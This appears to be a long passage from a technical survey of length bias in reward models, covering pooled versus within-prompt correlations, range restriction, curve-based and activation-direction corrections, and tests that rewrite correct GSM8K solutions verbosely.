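The RewardBench 2 and AlpacaEval columns use different responses and coefficients as well as different pooling, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. Fein and colleagues also computed pooled correlations for the AlpacaEval responses. Averaged over the five models, the absolute correlation was 0.316 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts.

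A rough calculation shows how strong the differences between prompts would have to be to explain this gap. If prompts account for half of the variance in both length and score, then

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho_{\text{between}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho_{\text{within}}$$

If the overall correlation is 0.316 and the within-prompt correlation is 0.10, the correlation between the prompts' average lengths and average scores must be about 0.53. Differences between prompts would then account for 0.27 of the 0.316.

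For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the pooled and within-prompt correlations even have opposite signs. Its pooled correlation with length on RewardBench 2 is 0.369, so a developer might expect it to pick long responses. Its within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval is −0.061, so best-of-64 selection should favor slightly shorter ones. Fein and colleagues don't list pooled AlpacaEval values for individual models, so part of this reversal may come from the change of benchmark.

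### Two corrections compared

The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations also matters when trying to remove a length preference. Fein and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the overall trend of score with length. They fitted it on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and applied it to the other 512. The average absolute pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt average rose slightly to 0.116.

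The second correction changes the reward model's internal activations. Fein and colleagues take the state of the network's final layer at the last token, average it over a set of long responses and over a set of short ones, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that points from short to long. For a new response with state h, they remove the component along that direction:

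$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the output layer is linear with weights w, the score changes to

$$r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The amount subtracted depends on how strongly the network's state resembles its state for long responses, and the formula doesn't use the character count. On AlpacaEval, the long set held the two longest of 64 responses to each prompt, and the short set the two shortest. Every prompt contributed equally to both sets, so differences between prompts cancel out of p, which probably explains much of the method's advantage within prompts.

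| Reward model | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | AlpacaEval, trend subtracted | AlpacaEval, direction removed | GSM8K, uncorrected | GSM8K, trend subtracted | GSM8K, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 |
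| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 |
| Average absolute value | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |

On AlpacaEval, all three Skywork models went from a positive correlation to a negative one, which suggests that the subtracted trend was too steep for responses to the same prompt. As a simplified example, suppose scores rise linearly with length, by 3 points per 1,000 characters in the pooled data but by only 1 point among responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the pooled trend then leaves a slope of −2 points per 1,000 characters within each prompt.

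On GSM8K, the correlations for the four newer models rose instead, from nearly zero to between 0.074 and 0.146. Subtracting a negative trend adds points for length, so this would happen if the pooled trend were negative, for instance because harder questions get longer solutions that are more often wrong. The change also lowered the share of correct picks from 71.5% to 67.9% when AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the best of 64 answers.

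Removing the direction brought every correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero, but the effect on the selected responses was mixed. Fein and colleagues compared the corrected models' choices with those of the uncorrected models, using AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. Four corrected models had win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. AllenAI-Llama-8B had a win rate of only 46.2%, although its correlation had shrunk to −0.011. In that model the direction apparently encoded useful information besides length. On GSM8K the average share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8% because DeBERTa improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

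The results also depend on the examples used to derive the direction. On RewardBench 2, a direction that Fein and colleagues derived from concise and wordy answers to mathematics questions cut DeBERTa's pooled correlation from 0.611 to 0.067 but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.369 to 0.441. The AllenAI model scores wordy mathematics answers too low, so reducing that penalty raised its scores for long responses in general. An evaluator who looked only at the pooled correlation would count this as a failure, even though the penalty on wordy answers had shrunk.

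*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes a related method that edits single neurons. The researchers find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with length and four other surface features, then fix those neurons at their median values. They tested the method by having reward models choose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. With GRM, a 2B model, the edit reduced the share of pairs in which the best response was the longer one from 54.9% to 51.7%. With FsfairX, a 7B model, the share stayed at about 63%. The researchers suggest the results differed because the edit changed 1.7% of GRM's neurons but only 0.085% of FsfairX's.

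### A second measurement of Skywork-Llama-8B

*PIKA* reports a correlation of 0.31, probably also for Skywork-Llama-8B, which was the project's default reward model. The length analysis doesn't name the model it used. *PIKA* calls the correlation "global", which suggests that it pools all 25,000 responses, and writes it as r without saying which coefficient it is. If it is a pooled correlation for this model, it is close to the 0.267 on RewardBench 2.

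The correlation within prompts may not be much lower. In *PIKA*, the longest of five responses won on 30.8% of prompts, which implies a within-prompt correlation of about 0.28 if scores and lengths are normally distributed. That is roughly twice the 0.134 for Skywork-Llama-8B on AlpacaEval.

The difference is likely due in part to how the responses were produced. GPT-4o wrote those in *PIKA*, answering specialist questions that call for detail. The AlpacaEval candidates apparently came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a far weaker model whose responses may more often be long because something went wrong. Nearly all the *PIKA* prompts also ask for long answers, so differences between prompts would raise the pooled correlation less.

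The highest-scoring responses in *PIKA* were only 7.5% longer than the lowest-scoring ones (5,343 characters versus 4,969). This is consistent with a correlation near 0.3, because the five candidates for each prompt probably had similar lengths.

### The Skywork models at 0.6B and 8B

The two Skywork-Qwen models allow a direct comparison of sizes because they share a training pipeline and a language model family. The table also includes Skywork-Llama-8B, which is the same size as the larger Qwen model but has a different base model.

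| Measure | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 69.8% | 85.4% | 89.4% |
| Pooled Spearman, RewardBench 2 | 0.465 | 0.296 | 0.267 |
| Within-prompt Pearson, AlpacaEval | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.134 |
| Within-prompt Pearson, GSM8K | −0.024 | −0.005 | 0.022 |
| Correct answers selected from 64, GSM8K | 65.8% | 71.9% | 68.3% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is wordy, GSM8K | 11.8 points | 13.9 points | 7.5 points |
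| Separability of wordy and concise answers after removing one direction | 0.770 | 0.655 | 0.587 |

The larger Qwen model has a much lower pooled correlation, and the intervals around the two values are far apart. Within prompts, the two models' correlations differ by only 0.023 on AlpacaEval, and both are close to zero on GSM8K. The larger model also loses slightly more accuracy on wordy correct answers. These results give little reason to expect shorter responses from best-of-N selection with the larger model.

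The last row of the table shows how well a classifier can separate wordy answers from concise ones using the reward model's final-layer state. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Before the correction, the value was 0.999 or higher for all three models. The correction, which removes one direction, left more information about length in the 0.6B model than in either 8B model. Fein and colleagues conclude that the smaller model represents length along several directions, which would make a one-direction correction less complete.

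Although its scores correlate less with length, Skywork-Qwen-8B appears to give at least as many points for length as Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, but other features move its scores much further. The 95% intervals around the average scores on RewardBench 2 are about 1.7 to 2 times as wide for the larger model. Both models scored the same responses, so the larger model's scores must vary about that much more. Multiplying the correlation by the spread gives the effect of length in points, up to a constant shared by both models, though only approximately because these are rank correlations. If the smaller model's spread is set to 1, the effect is 0.465 for the smaller model and between 0.50 and 0.59 for the larger one.

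### Other comparisons of size

The correlation between score and length also fell with size in Bu and colleagues' ordinary reward models for WebGPT, from a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with Vicuna-7B to 0.27 with Vicuna-13B. Accuracy rose only from 62.2% to 63.3%, so more accurate scoring of content can hardly explain the whole drop. Singhal and colleagues also trained a 13B reward model but report only its accuracy.

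*WorldPM* covers three sizes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 7B and 72B on about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, with the same learning rate and batch size for each and a single pass through the data. They measured length dependence with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The variables here are whether the first response in a pair is the longer one and whether the model scores it higher. If the order within pairs is random, phi reduces to

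$$\varphi = 2P - 1$$

where P is the share of pairs in which the model scores the longer response higher. This is the same as the average correlation within pairs, so it isn't affected by differences between prompts.

On held-out pairs, phi tended to fall as model size and the amount of training data increased. It remained above the value for the forum votes, so the models still favored longer responses more than the voters did. Accuracy during training suggests that phi fell because the model improved on pairs where the chosen response was shorter. At an early stage, it ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the chosen response was longer, which was the more common case, and 57% when it was shorter. The first figure then stayed roughly level, while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

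Selection tests gave a similar result. When the 7B and 72B models each chose the best of 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 72B model's choices were shorter on average. Both models' choices became shorter with more training. This difference between the models might not have been visible from accuracy alone, because on test sets that record people's or GPT-4's preferences, the 72B model was not clearly better than the 7B model until the researchers adjusted for length and formatting.

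Reward models from different developers show no such trend. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* compares GRM and FsfairX with INF, a 70B model that had the highest score on RewardBench in December 2025. The next table gives their results without any correction. The labeling column shows how often the best of five responses was longer than the worst.

| Reward model | Size | RewardBench accuracy, longer chosen | RewardBench accuracy, shorter chosen | Longer response preferred in labeling | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard |
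|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 2B | 89.9% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 7B | 95.1% | 77.9% | 63.2% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| INF | 70B | 96.7% | 95.7% | 50.8% | 92.8% | 52.4% |

The 7B model favors length most, and the 2B model favors it only slightly. If scores and lengths are normally distributed within prompts, the labeling shares correspond to within-prompt correlations of about 0.07 for GRM, 0.20 for FsfairX and 0.01 for INF. The three models differ in training data and base model as well as size, so these figures can't isolate the effect of size, but they show that a small reward model can have a weak preference for length.

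On RM-Bench, accuracy is higher on the Easy split than on the Hard split by about 41 points for the 2B model, 39 for the 7B model and 40 for the 70B model. The splits vary formatting as well as length, so the 70B model's nearly even labeling doesn't mean style has no effect on its scores. It still gets almost half of the Hard comparisons wrong.

Comparing two sizes from one series can show which trained model has the lower correlation on a given set of responses, but not how correlation changes across other sizes. A drop between 0.6B and 8B could level off or reverse at 70B. Separating the effect of size from chance would also require training each size several times. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B may differ in more than size, since developers often train the small and large members of a family differently. The Skywork, Vicuna and *WorldPM* results all point to a weaker correlation in larger models,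 so a real effect is likely for models trained on the same data. However, the drop in correlation ranges from 0.02 to 0.24 across the two pairs of models, depending on the measure and the training data.

### The base language model

The two 8B Skywork models share a training pipeline but have different base models. Their pooled correlations on RewardBench 2 are 0.296 for the Qwen model and 0.267 for the Llama model, with overlapping intervals. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model's within-prompt correlation is about twice the Qwen model's, at 0.134 against 0.065. This difference of 0.069 is three times the difference between the two sizes of Qwen model on the same measure, but on the pooled measure size makes a larger difference than base model, at 0.169 against 0.029.

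Among Zhao and colleagues' models for HH, the average correlation within pairs was higher for Gemma2-9B (0.38) than for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B (0.30), so here the difference between model families outweighed any reduction due to size.

A shared base doesn't guarantee similar results either. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B both come from Llama 3.1 8B models, yet their within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval are 0.134 and −0.061. This 0.195 gap is larger than the gap between the two Qwen sizes or between the Qwen and Llama bases. The most likely cause is the developers' choice of preference data and training method.

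## How the correlation varies with response length

Each coefficient reduces the relation between score and length to one number. This works well if every additional token adds about the same number of points, but scores may rise with length among short responses and level off or fall among long ones. Suppose five responses of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens have scores of 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1. The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients are all 0, although length predicts the score exactly. The Pearson coefficient is +0.98 for the three shortest responses and −0.98 for the three longest.

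If reward model scores rise with response length and then level off, the plateau is hard to notice from the correlation coefficient, which stays positive. A developer who sees a correlation of 0.5 may expect a 900-token response to outscore a 600-token one, even if scores stop rising at 200 tokens.

### Plotting score against length

The simplest check is to sort the responses into length buckets and plot the average score in each. Narrow buckets show more detail but are noisier. With 500 responses of at most 256 tokens, 20-token buckets hold about 38 responses on average, and the standard error of a bucket's average score is about 0.16 times the standard deviation of its scores. The buckets for the shortest and longest responses usually hold far fewer, so the plot should show the number of responses in each bucket.

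Local regression doesn't use fixed buckets. At each length, it fits a straight line to the responses of similar length, weighting the nearest ones most, and the line's value at that length becomes a point on the curve. The main setting is the share of responses used to fit each line. If the share is too small, the curve follows noise, and if it is too large, the curve smooths out real bends.

Both methods usually pool responses to different prompts. If most of the longest responses answer one kind of question, the curve at those lengths partly reflects how the reward model scores answers to that kind of question. An evaluator can estimate a within-prompt curve by fitting a regression with a constant for each prompt and a term for each length bucket.

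A third option is to compute the correlation separately for short, middle and long responses, but this can make a straight-line relationship look curved. If lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 300 tokens and the overall correlation is 0.50, the correlation within each third is only about 0.19, even if an extra token changes the score by the same average amount at every length. The slope, in points per 100 tokens, would be the same in all three groups, so it is the better figure to compare.

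### Range restriction

The drop from 0.50 to 0.19 is an example of range restriction: a correlation shrinks when the responses differ less in length. Suppose that score rises in a straight line with length and that the scatter around the line is the same at every length. If the standard deviation of length is multiplied by k, a correlation of ρ becomes

$$\rho' = \frac{k\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+k^2\rho^2}}$$

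Halving the standard deviation of response length reduces a correlation of 0.50 to 0.25/√0.8125, or about 0.28, even though the same reward model adds just as many points per token.

| Original correlation | Spread doubled | Spread halved | Spread quartered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

A token limit narrows the range of response lengths, which can lower the correlation. Suppose a model's responses would average 200 tokens without a limit, with a standard deviation of 80 tokens and a correlation of 0.50 between score and length. If lengths are roughly normally distributed, about 24% of responses reach a limit of 256 tokens. Dropping these responses leaves a standard deviation of 59 tokens and a correlation of 0.39. Keeping them and recording their length as 256 gives a standard deviation of 64 tokens and a correlation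 of 0.42, provided that the reward model doesn't give them lower scores for stopping mid-sentence.

Singhal and colleagues measured their Stack correlation of 0.55 under the same limit. If the limit cut the standard deviation of length to 80% of its natural value, as in the example, the correlation without it would have been about 0.64, roughly halfway to WebGPT's 0.72. They don't report the standard deviations needed to check this.

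The correlation can differ greatly between datasets because response lengths vary more in some than in others. Suppose a reward model scores a set of short answers whose lengths have a standard deviation of 30 tokens and a set of long answers with a standard deviation of 120. If the slope and scatter were the same in both sets, a correlation of 0.30 for the short answers would correspond to 0.78 for the long ones. The variation in length also depends on where the responses come from. When Huang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, about 80% of pairs from a single model differed by less than 600 characters, compared with fewer than 40% of pairs from different models.

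The formula doesn't apply if the relation is curved. If score rises with the logarithm of length, it rises as much from 50 to 100 tokens as from 500 to 1,000. A dataset of long answers can then have a much larger standard deviation in tokens without a higher correlation.

### Scores by length on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD

Singhal and colleagues grouped responses from their SFT models into 20-token length buckets and found that average scores generally rose with length on all three datasets. They also measured how each bucket's average changed after reinforcement learning. Standard training on WebGPT and Stack had left little overlap in length between the old and new responses, so they used a version that tripled the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Scores within buckets rose unevenly, accounting for 15% of the total gain on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. The rest came from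 the shift to longer responses.

The WebGPT results weakly suggest that the curve gradually flattens as length increases. With the stronger penalty, average length rose from 100 to 120 tokens, and the added length contributed about 0.17 points, or 0.85 per 100 tokens. With standard training, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and the added length contributed about 0.80 points, or 0.62 per 100 tokens. The evidence is weak because the calculation uses only average lengths, and because another table in the same paper gives different total gains for the two runs (0.39 and 0.70 points instead of 0.20 and 0.82), although those gains are also larger per token over the shorter range.

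### A fitted curve for HH

Zhao and colleagues plotted the test-set scores of their ordinary HH reward models, including the one built on Qwen2.5-7B, against response length, with averages for each 25-token bucket. They then trained a small second network, the fitting model, to predict the reward model's score from response length alone.

The fitting model first converts the length ℓ into 32 numbers:

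$$\text{LE}(\ell) = \left[\sin\frac{\ell}{10000^{2j/32}},\ \cos\frac{\ell}{10000^{2j/32}}\right], \qquad j = 0, \dots, 15$$

A two-layer residual network, in which each layer adds an adjustment to its input, predicts the score from the response length. The length is encoded as waves with periods from about 6 to about 35,000 tokens, so the network can represent both sharp bends and slow trends. The training loss is the squared error minus the absolute Pearson correlation between predicted and actual scores. Pearson correlation measures a linear relation, but the fitted curve can still bend because the average score at each length both minimizes the squared error and gives the highest correlation that any function of length can reach. With enough data, the fitted curve is therefore a smooth version of the bucket averages.

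The score rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens. An earlier version of the paper describes slower, uneven growth between 100 and 200 tokens and no trend distinguishable from noise above 200. The current version describes a single phase after 100 tokens, in which the curve is flatter or falls slightly.

Lamparth and colleagues consider the flattening consistent with each extra token adding less information as a response gets longer. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. HH replies average about 80 tokens, so the curve above 200 tokens is based on relatively few replies, and a modest upward trend would be hard to distinguish from none. The reward model was also trained on few comparisons between long replies. The curve combines all prompts, so the longest replies may answer different kinds of questions from the rest.

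The bend at 100 tokens is probably specific to this dataset. Singhal and colleagues found that on WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in score came from lengthening the average response from 100 to 230 tokens.

### Correcting for a curve

Zhao and colleagues call their correction FiMi-RM. Training alternates every eight steps between updating the fitting model and the reward model. The reward model's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus the absolute correlation between its scores and the fitted curve. ODIN's penalty instead uses the correlation with length itself. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B from the paper's earlier version. The fourth column is calculated from the accuracies and leaves out pairs of equal length. The longer response is the labeled choice in 59% of the remaining pairs.

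| Reward model | Accuracy, longer chosen | Accuracy, shorter chosen | Longer scored higher | Average length, best of 8 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1% | 58.7% | 64% | 170 tokens | 70.3% |
| ODIN | 78.7% | 60.0% | 63% | 123 tokens | 71.6% |
| FiMi-RM | 71.2% | 67.4% | 55% | 146 tokens | 72.8% |

On the test pairs, ODIN scores the longer response higher almost as often as the ordinary model does, yet in best-of-8 selection it picks the shortest responses of the three models. This could happen if scores level off with length, because a model can then satisfy a penalty on the linear correlation with scores that rise among short responses and fall among long ones. Such a model would score the longer reply higher in most HH pairs, where replies are short, but favor shorter responses among the longer candidates in the selection test. Nobody has tested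 this explanation, but scores can still vary with length when their linear correlation with it is zero.

FiMi-RM scores the longer response higher slightly less often than the labels mark it as preferred, so it may remove some of people's real preference for longer responses. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and that the right correlation may not be zero.

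### Subtracting the curve from finished scores

The method that Huang and colleagues propose needs no training. They write the score of a response y to a prompt x, with length ℓ in characters, as

$$r(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) + b(\ell)$$

where r* is the underlying quality and b depends only on length. The correction has three steps:

1. Collect the scores and lengths of many responses.
2. Estimate the average score at each length by local regression.
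3. Subtract that estimate from each response's score.

For example, if the curve is at 1.0 for 500 characters and 1.8 for 1,500, a 1,500-character response that scored 0.5 points higher than a 500-character one scores 0.3 points lower after the correction.

To find the curve's value at length ℓ, the regression uses a fixed share of the responses, those closest in length. If D is the distance to the farthest of these, a response of length ℓⱼ gets the weight

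$$w_j = \left(1 - \left(\frac{|\ell_j - \ell|}{D}\right)^3\right)^3$$

The method then fits a weighted straight line, gives less weight to responses whose scores are far from the curve, and refits, so that a few extreme scores cannot pull the curve towards them.

Subtracting the whole curve is right only if quality is unrelated to length. The method also requires enough responses at each length and a bias that changes slowly with length.

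Huang and colleagues applied the correction to 33 reward models on RewardBench. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.93 points with local regression alone and by 3.11 points when they first subtracted a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character. Local regression alone lowered accuracy for five models, by at most about one point. The average absolute Spearman correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. That near-zero value is weak evidence about new responses, because they estimated the curve from the same 5,970 responses on which they measured the correlation. The fixed penalty alone lowered the average correlation only to 0.209 and left some models scoring short responses higher.

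Models with a stronger preference for length improved more. The Spearman correlation between length preference and improvement was 0.47 for RewardBench overall and 0.76 for Chat Hard, its most difficult subset. Part of this correlation comes from the benchmark, where always choosing the shorter response gets 60% accuracy overall and 90% on Chat Hard. Lowering the scores of long responses will therefore usually help a model that favors them. These accuracies also show that quality is related to length in this benchmark. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated curve, more than the method's assumption would justify.

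The exact shape of the curve had little effect on accuracy. On RewardBench, each local line used 90% of the responses, so the curve could bend only gently. When this share varied from 10% to 100%, the average gain stayed between 2.68 and 2.96 points. A method that needs only the overall trend can work on a pooled benchmark, but Fein and colleagues found that this trend can be wrong for responses to the same prompt.

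The correction also shortened the responses of models trained on the adjusted scores. When Huang and colleagues used FsfairX to choose training pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the correction reduced average length on AlpacaEval from 2,404 to 1,867 characters and raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% to 51.4%. A multiplier lets users subtract only part of the curve. Huang and colleagues recommend adjusting the multiplier when length and quality are known to be related, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer.

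### Responses of more than a thousand tokens

The curves for WebGPT, Stack, RLCD and HH cover responses of a few hundred tokens at most, while current models often write thousands, and there is little evidence on longer responses. The correlation of 0.31 in *PIKA* comes from responses that average about 1,300 tokens, so a positive correlation can persist far beyond the length at which the HH curve flattened, at least with a different reward model and different prompts. But *PIKA* has no such curve, so its correlation could come from the whole range of lengths or only from the shorter responses.

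The benchmark paper *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models do significantly worse at judging long texts than their high overall performance suggests. The effect of response length also differs between reward models, so one model's curve does not reliably predict another's. Most language models had trouble writing more than 1,000 tokens on request, and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 because it could produce more than 2,000. An evaluator who collects long responses from only the models that can write them risks confusing the effect of length with the quality of those models.

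A correction for length can also affect long responses more than short ones. When Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B, scores changed little for shorter responses and more as length increased. Testing only short responses would have missed most of the effect.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer, can be far longer than the answer itself. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examined ten reasoning models on mathematics and science problems and found that, for the same question, shorter traces more often ended in a correct answer.

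Length itself may not be the cause. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy for a small Qwen3 reasoning model, because its longer traces came disproportionately from harder problems. When the researchers compared traces that followed the same plan and differed only in wording length, the relation fell to about zero. On GSM8K, longer wording still helped some models without reasoning training.

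An accurate reward model should therefore often score long traces lower, even if length itself doesn't affect its scores. Subtracting the curve would then raise the scores of long traces that were correctly scored low. Huang and colleagues' proposed correction is risky here unless the evaluator first accounts for correctness.

Most of the direct evidence concerns single steps of a solution, which process reward models score separately. *CoLD* (2025) found that these models consistently gave a step a higher score when it was made longer without changing its logic. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini made the opposite error when judging reasoning steps, rating those of up to 200 characters too low by 7 to 10 percentage points and longer ones too low by about 30. However, GPT-5-mini is a general language model acting as a judge, and the longer steps tended to come later in the trace and to contain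 calculations, which may have been harder to judge.

None of these papers reports the correlation between a reward model's score and the length of a whole reasoning trace. To measure it, an evaluator could sample many traces for each question and plot score against length separately for traces with correct and incorrect final answers. If the score still rises or falls with length within both groups, the correctness of the final answer cannot be the reason.

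## Does added length itself raise the score?

Even among answers that are all correct, scores may rise with length because the longer answers explain more or because a better model wrote them. To measure the effect of length itself, an evaluator has to change the length of a response and score it again.

### Why the correlation can't settle it

A reward model that ignores length can still give scores that correlate with length. Longer responses may contain more of the information the prompt asks for, or come from stronger language models. When the correlation is pooled across prompts, some prompts may also call for long responses and get high scores for unrelated reasons.

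For example, suppose that half the responses to a prompt come from a strong model and half from a weak one. The strong model's responses average 400 tokens and a quality of 3, and the weak model's average 200 tokens and a quality of 1. For each model, length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. If the reward model's score is exactly the quality, the correlation is

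$$\rho = \frac{100}{\sqrt{12{,}500 \times 2}} \approx 0.63$$

This is a within-prompt correlation because all the responses answer the same prompt. Sampling every response from one model would remove the difference between writers, but the longer responses may still include an extra example, and the shorter ones may miss part of the question. Collecting more responses doesn't separate length from these differences either. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that comparing average scores mixes up correlated features however large the dataset is.

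### The case for a legitimate correlation

The best argument that part of the correlation is legitimate is that people often prefer longer answers for good reasons. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write ordinary, concise and detailed answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, then asked 25 people who work with language models to compare the concise and detailed answers with the ordinary ones. The detailed answers won 61.6% of comparisons and the concise ones 10.8%. A reward model that scored all three kinds equally would poorly predict these people's preferences.

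Hu and colleagues explain such preferences by dividing response quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length. In their account, length affects preferences mainly because longer responses contain more information.

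The main tests used GPT-4 as a prompted judge, which reads two answers and picks the better one, rather than a reward model. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also won well under half of their comparisons, although their measured information was similar to that of ordinary answers. Detailed answers won 65.8% of theirs, and concise ones won 16.0%. So the judge favored added detail, but not added text in general.

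Adding words also stopped helping past a certain point. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers within set word ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which average 364 words. The judge's preference for the range-limited answers rose from 21% when they averaged 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913.

The evidence for reward models is much more limited. Hu and colleagues scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten open reward models, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. For nine of them, the average rose more from concise to ordinary than from ordinary to detailed. The same model wrote all the answers to the same instructions, so neither the writer nor the prompt explains the differences. But length and information increased together, and Hu and colleagues didn't test the reward models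 on the repeated or padded answers, so these results can't show whether length or information raised the scores.

FsfairX's average scores were −1.40 for concise answers, 1.83 for ordinary ones and 2.68 for detailed ones, which allows a rough comparison with people. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between detailed and ordinary answers corresponds to a 70% preference for the detailed answer, compared with 61.6% among people. The gap between ordinary and concise answers corresponds to a 96% preference for the ordinary answer, compared with 89% among people. FsfairX may therefore exaggerate a human preference, but much of the difference could arise because a probability calculated from an average gap is usually more extreme than the average of the probabilities for individual pairs.

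Even a useful preference for detail should not lead a reward model to favor a longer wrong answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* gives an example with the question of why leaves change color in autumn. FsfairX scored a short, correct answer at −3.047 and a long, well-formatted answer that invents an "autumn hormone" at −3.031. The difference is tiny, but a reward model that judged content well would have scored the correct answer clearly higher.

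### Making a correct answer longer

Fein and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, where the final answer to each question is either right or wrong. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote each correct solution much more verbosely, raising the average to 477 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the original and then the verbose rewrite.

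The last column of the table repeats the verbose test after they removed the length direction from the reward model's final-layer activations.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Change in points | Verbose, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 81.4% |
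| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance on the original solutions, so its 83.7% on the verbose ones doesn't show mathematical ability. If making the incorrect solution verbose raised its score as much, DeBERTa would probably choose the wrong solution just as often. Fein and colleagues don't report this comparison.

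All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the incorrect solution outscored the correct one on 43.8% of questions, up from 18.8%. The incorrect solution was the same in both tests, so the correct solution's score must have fallen on at least a quarter of the questions.

These falls can be consistent with the models' positive pooled correlations on RewardBench 2 (0.369 for AllenAI-Llama-8B). That benchmark compares responses to many kinds of prompt, and a longer response there may also be better. In the mathematics test, the prompt and the final answer stay the same. A reward model can give high scores to responses that are long because the task needs it and still penalize a school mathematics solution expanded to nearly three times its original length.

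Even a within-prompt correlation on the same kind of question can fail to show the penalty. AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation on GSM8K is only 0.030. That test used ordinary samples, few of which are likely to resemble a deliberately padded solution. The samples' lengths also vary for other reasons, such as a mistake in the calculation.

The rewrite changes more than length. The prompt asked for a solution at least two to three times as long, with more explanation, more detail on each step and additional context. The rewriting model could also have introduced errors, repeated itself or changed the formatting. A lower score might therefore be a reasonable judgment that the solution had become tedious or less clear. Without people's ratings of the same texts, it's hard to tell how much of the penalty is a fault in the reward model. Ranking an incorrect solution above a correct one is still a fault,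 at least where the rewrite stayed correct.

Removing the length direction recovered most of the lost accuracy for AllenAI-Llama-8B and the two Qwen models. For the four newer models, it changed accuracy on the concise solutions by at most 0.7 points. The texts did not change, so the recovery shows that this direction in the network's state contributed to the penalty. But Fein and colleagues derived the direction from concise and verbose solutions of the same kind, so it can also represent other features of the rewrites.

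A fuller test would include a concise and a verbose version of both a correct and an incorrect solution to each question. If verbosity lowered both scores equally, the ranking would change only when one solution was concise and the other verbose. If it lowered the correct solution's score more, the reward model would also be worse at recognizing correctness in long texts. The current test can't distinguish between these two problems.

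### Rewriting twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) is a method for removing the changes that a rewriting model makes unintentionally. Reber and colleagues define the effect of length as the average change in score when a response becomes long instead of short and everything else stays the same:

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

Here X is the prompt, Y(1) is the long version of a response and Y(0) is the short version. A dataset normally contains only one of the two, so a language model has to write the other. But language models also correct spelling, tidy formatting and change the tone, even when told not to.

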